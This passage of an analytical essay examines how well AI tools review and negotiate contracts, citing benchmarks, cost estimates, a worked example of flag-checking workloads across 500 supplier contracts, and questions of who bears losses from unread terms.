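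That last score is low partly because one error fails the whole task. In June, the best plain model met about 83 percent of Harvey's individual requirements. If each task had ten requirements and errors were independent, a model that accurate would complete only about 16 percent of tasks perfectly. Lawyers might not do very well by that standard either, but *Parthenon Law* (2026) notes that nobody has run a controlled test of lawyers on Harvey's 1,251 tasks.

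The difference in cost is much clearer. *Parthenon Law* measured an AI cost of $0.81 per task and estimated that a lawyer would need 12.6 hours, or about $4,400 at $349 an hour. The lawyer's time is a rough estimate based on task complexity, and the AI figure excludes the cost of having someone check the result. Even if the lawyer estimate is ten times too high, the AI costs hundreds of times less.

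Lawyers and models also make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. Harvey reported in *Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) that lawyers working with its tool scored at least 5 percent higher than either lawyers or the tool alone, on a benchmark with more than 4,000 data points. Lawyers occasionally swapped the buyer and seller or missed a key phrase. Models more often assumed details about a related agreement they hadn't seen, or read a question too literally. This is another vendor's test of its own product, but the errors it describes are believable.

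### Missing clauses and clauses that interact

Finding a clause is the easiest part of review, and models still miss some. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find 26 kinds of information, such as the governing law and the limits on liability, in 24 contracts that lawyers had labeled. GPT-5.4 found 90 percent of the labeled items, but 31 percent of its answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 found 86 percent, and 22 percent of its answers were wrong. The scoring was strict about the form of some answers, so some of these errors may be harmless. The researchers work for Onit, whose smaller model had the best overall score.

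A tool may also find only some of the relevant clauses. Vals AI asked each tool for all the text disclaiming warranties in a contract with three such clauses. Every tool found at least one, but none found all three.

A missing clause is harder to notice because there is no text to flag. The tool has to check the whole contract for each protection in the playbook, including under unexpected headings. Omissions can be very expensive. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, a dispute over casino work in which the contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission left the contractor liable for $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

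Roy Choudhury and colleagues altered more than 7,500 contracts, in some cases by removing important information, and tested whether four models could detect the changes. On one set of omissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 96 percent, but about half of its alarms were false. If half the contracts in a test have been altered, a program that flags every contract does about as well. All four models were small or are now old, so the result is more useful as a warning against reading detection rates without false alarm rates than as a measure of current tools.

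*Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested ten newer open models on judging whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The best model was right 81.2 percent of the time. That average covers all three answers, so it doesn't show how well the model recognized when a contract didn't mention the statement.

*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) found that termination clauses written by AI models tended to lack a cure period, which is time to fix a breach before the other side can cancel. The models' confidentiality clauses often didn't specify whether the duty of secrecy outlasts the contract. Clauses with these gaps can still read well, so a reviewer who checks only what is on the page may approve them.

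Models are good at filling a gap in a contract once someone points it out. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked models to predict it from the rest of the text. The models were right nearly nine times in ten. But they were told that a term was missing, which a reviewer would have to notice unprompted.

Clauses that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, one clause may promise compensation for defects while another sets conditions that nobody can meet. A tool that compares one clause at a time with a playbook would probably approve both. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) tested a program called ContractCheck on a 21-page agreement for the sale of a company. The agreement contained five planted inconsistencies, including one that made compensation impossible, and the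 program could detect all five. It looked for kinds of conflict that its developers had defined, so it might miss a new kind.

Even routine consistency checks are difficult for general models. *ContractScrub* tests models on the final check before signing, when lawyers look for wrong references, misused defined terms and inconsistent language. Only one model found more than 60 percent of the errors on average across categories. According to *Thomson* (2026), the benchmark has 3,014 items in 44 contracts, and 689 of those items are capitalized terms that the contract never defines. Many such slips are harmless, but an undefined term in a payment clause can lead to a lawsuit.

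### Five hundred supplier contracts

Suppose a company has 500 supplier contracts with 40 clauses each, or 20,000 clauses, and 200 of those clauses would harm it. Its review tool misses 3 percent of the harmful clauses and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

missed clauses = 200 × 3% = 6

false alarms = 19,800 × 5% = 990

The tool also correctly flags 194 clauses, so a lawyer has 1,184 flags to check, 84 percent of which are false alarms. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), one reviewer took 8.25 hours to check 99 AI answers about contracts, or five minutes each. At that speed, checking all the flags would take about 99 hours, including 82.5 hours on false alarms. Reviewers of other contracts in the same study took 6 to 17 minutes per answer, and at 17 minutes the flags would take about 335 hours.

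Reading all 20,000 clauses at five minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, nearly a full working year. At $349 an hour, that would cost about $547,000 more than checking only the flags, and it would catch at most six more harmful clauses. Even if lawyers caught all six, the extra reading would be worthwhile only if a missed clause cost the company more than about $91,000 on average. Most harmful clauses in supplier contracts probably cost less than that, but a single one like the omission in *Perini* would cost many times what the company saved by checking only the flags.

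The company can also adjust the tool. The next table assumes five minutes per flag.

| Tool | Harmful clauses missed | False alarms | Hours to check all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 3%, wrongly flags 5% | 6 | 990 | 99 |
| Misses 3%, wrongly flags 1% | 6 | 198 | 33 |
| Misses 1%, wrongly flags 15% | 2 | 2,970 | 264 |
| Misses 10%, wrongly flags 5% | 20 | 990 | 98 |

Compared with the first row, the cautious tool in the third row catches four more harmful clauses but takes 165 more hours. That is about $14,400 of a lawyer's time for each extra clause caught. Many companies would pay that to catch a harmful clause on liability but not one on delivery times, so it makes sense to set the tool differently for each subject.

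The 10 percent in the last row matches the share of items GPT-5.4 missed in the test by Lincoln and colleagues. That test used a different task, but it suggests that 3 percent is optimistic. The lawyer's workload is nearly the same in the first and last rows, so the company couldn't tell from the number of flags that its tool was missing three times as much. As with public comments, planting harmful clauses as a test would reveal more than random checks. The company could also have a lawyer read the liability clause in every contract, flagged or not. Reading 500 clauses at five minutes each would take 42 hours.

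None of these figures include missing protections. If the playbook lists 15 protections that every contract should have, the tool must make another 7,500 checks, each covering a whole contract.

### When both sides use AI

AI could make negotiations longer. Drafting extra clauses takes almost no effort, and a tool that flags every small departure from a playbook gives the other side's tool more to process. If suppliers doubled the number of clauses in the 500 contracts without adding harmful ones, false alarms would rise from 990 to 1,990. micro1 found that models in RedlineBench's simulated negotiations shared a weakness in deciding which issues matter most, which would likely lead to long lists of objections and more rounds.

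Unlike an agency, a company can refuse to read a bloated draft. It can insist on its own form and use ordinary comparison software to see what the other side changed. If both sides start from a standard form and only five of its 40 clauses vary, a lawyer can read all 2,500 variable clauses in the 500 contracts in about 208 hours without AI. Companies had this option before LLMs, but they have more reason to use it now that padding a draft takes so little effort.

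Arbel and Hoffman's results also point toward shorter contracts. If a model can usually infer a missing term from the rest of the deal, the parties may not need to write everything down. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts could treat a model's prediction as evidence open to challenge, and that parties could include a "Choice of Model" clause. A party might then try to steer the prediction through the wording of the rest of the contract, which would give the other side's lawyers something new to check.

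There is little direct evidence on whether AI has changed the length of real contracts or the number of rounds they go through. Zhang and colleagues report that billable hours rose by only 0.1 percent in 2025 at 50 of the largest US law firms, while midsize firms' hours grew by about 5 percent in the second half of the year. These figures don't suggest a dramatic rise or fall in legal work. But they cover all billable work, including litigation, and faster work on each contract could offset an increase in rounds.

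*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between AI agents acting as buyers and suppliers. In theory, rational agents in this setting should agree within two rounds whenever a deal can benefit both. More capable agents captured more of the possible gains from trade and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

Deadline pressure can also help AI agents negotiate better terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) had agents negotiate agreements in a board game. When both players needed each other, those who used deadline pressure secured an average of 1.3 more points than they gave up, but the tactic usually lost points when one player was less dependent on the other. The agents bargained over a few quantities, so the experiments are weak evidence about a 40-clause contract, but they give a small firm with a cheap tool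 some reason to worry about a customer with a better one.

### Who bears the loss

A consumer or small firm that signs a contract without noticing a harmful clause generally bears the loss under the duty to read. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each of 40 clauses would charge about $1,160, which makes little sense for a $3,000 purchase. At the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier, a general-purpose model could read a 10,000-word contract for about 20 cents. It won't have a playbook, but it can point out an automatic renewal or a large cancellation fee.

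The price of a tool is therefore a smaller obstacle than a lack of bargaining power. A consumer who discovers a bad term in a software license usually can't negotiate, and can only accept it or buy elsewhere. Software that read every license automatically might finally create the informed minority that Schwartz and Wilde described. But their argument depends on sellers being unable to tell who is informed. If a seller can recognize the customers whose software flags bad terms, it can offer better terms only to them and leave everyone else with the old ones.

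Unread terms can also hurt people after they sign. Most people see agreeing to standard terms as less meaningful than agreeing to negotiated ones, according to Wilkinson-Ryan (2023). Yet *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies in which fine print had a harmful psychological effect on consumers who later discovered that a seller had deceived them. A chatbot could help these consumers by explaining that fraud may make the contract unenforceable, or make things worse by quoting the fine print as if it settled the matter.

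*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes a rule that would shift some of the work to sellers. Sellers could enforce unexpected, unfavorable terms only if they listed them in a standard warning box, with the most important first. They would have to leave out terms that meet or exceed what consumers expect, so they couldn't hide one bad term among fifty ordinary ones. The rule would protect people who have no AI tool, and sellers couldn't get around it by adding 40 pages to the contract.

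Courts have started to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. These rulings involve customers who relied on a company's statements, so they don't settle what happens when a business signs a contract that its own software drafted or reviewed badly. The duty to read suggests that the business would normally be bound. It could try to recover the loss from the software vendor, unless their contract limits the vendor's liability.
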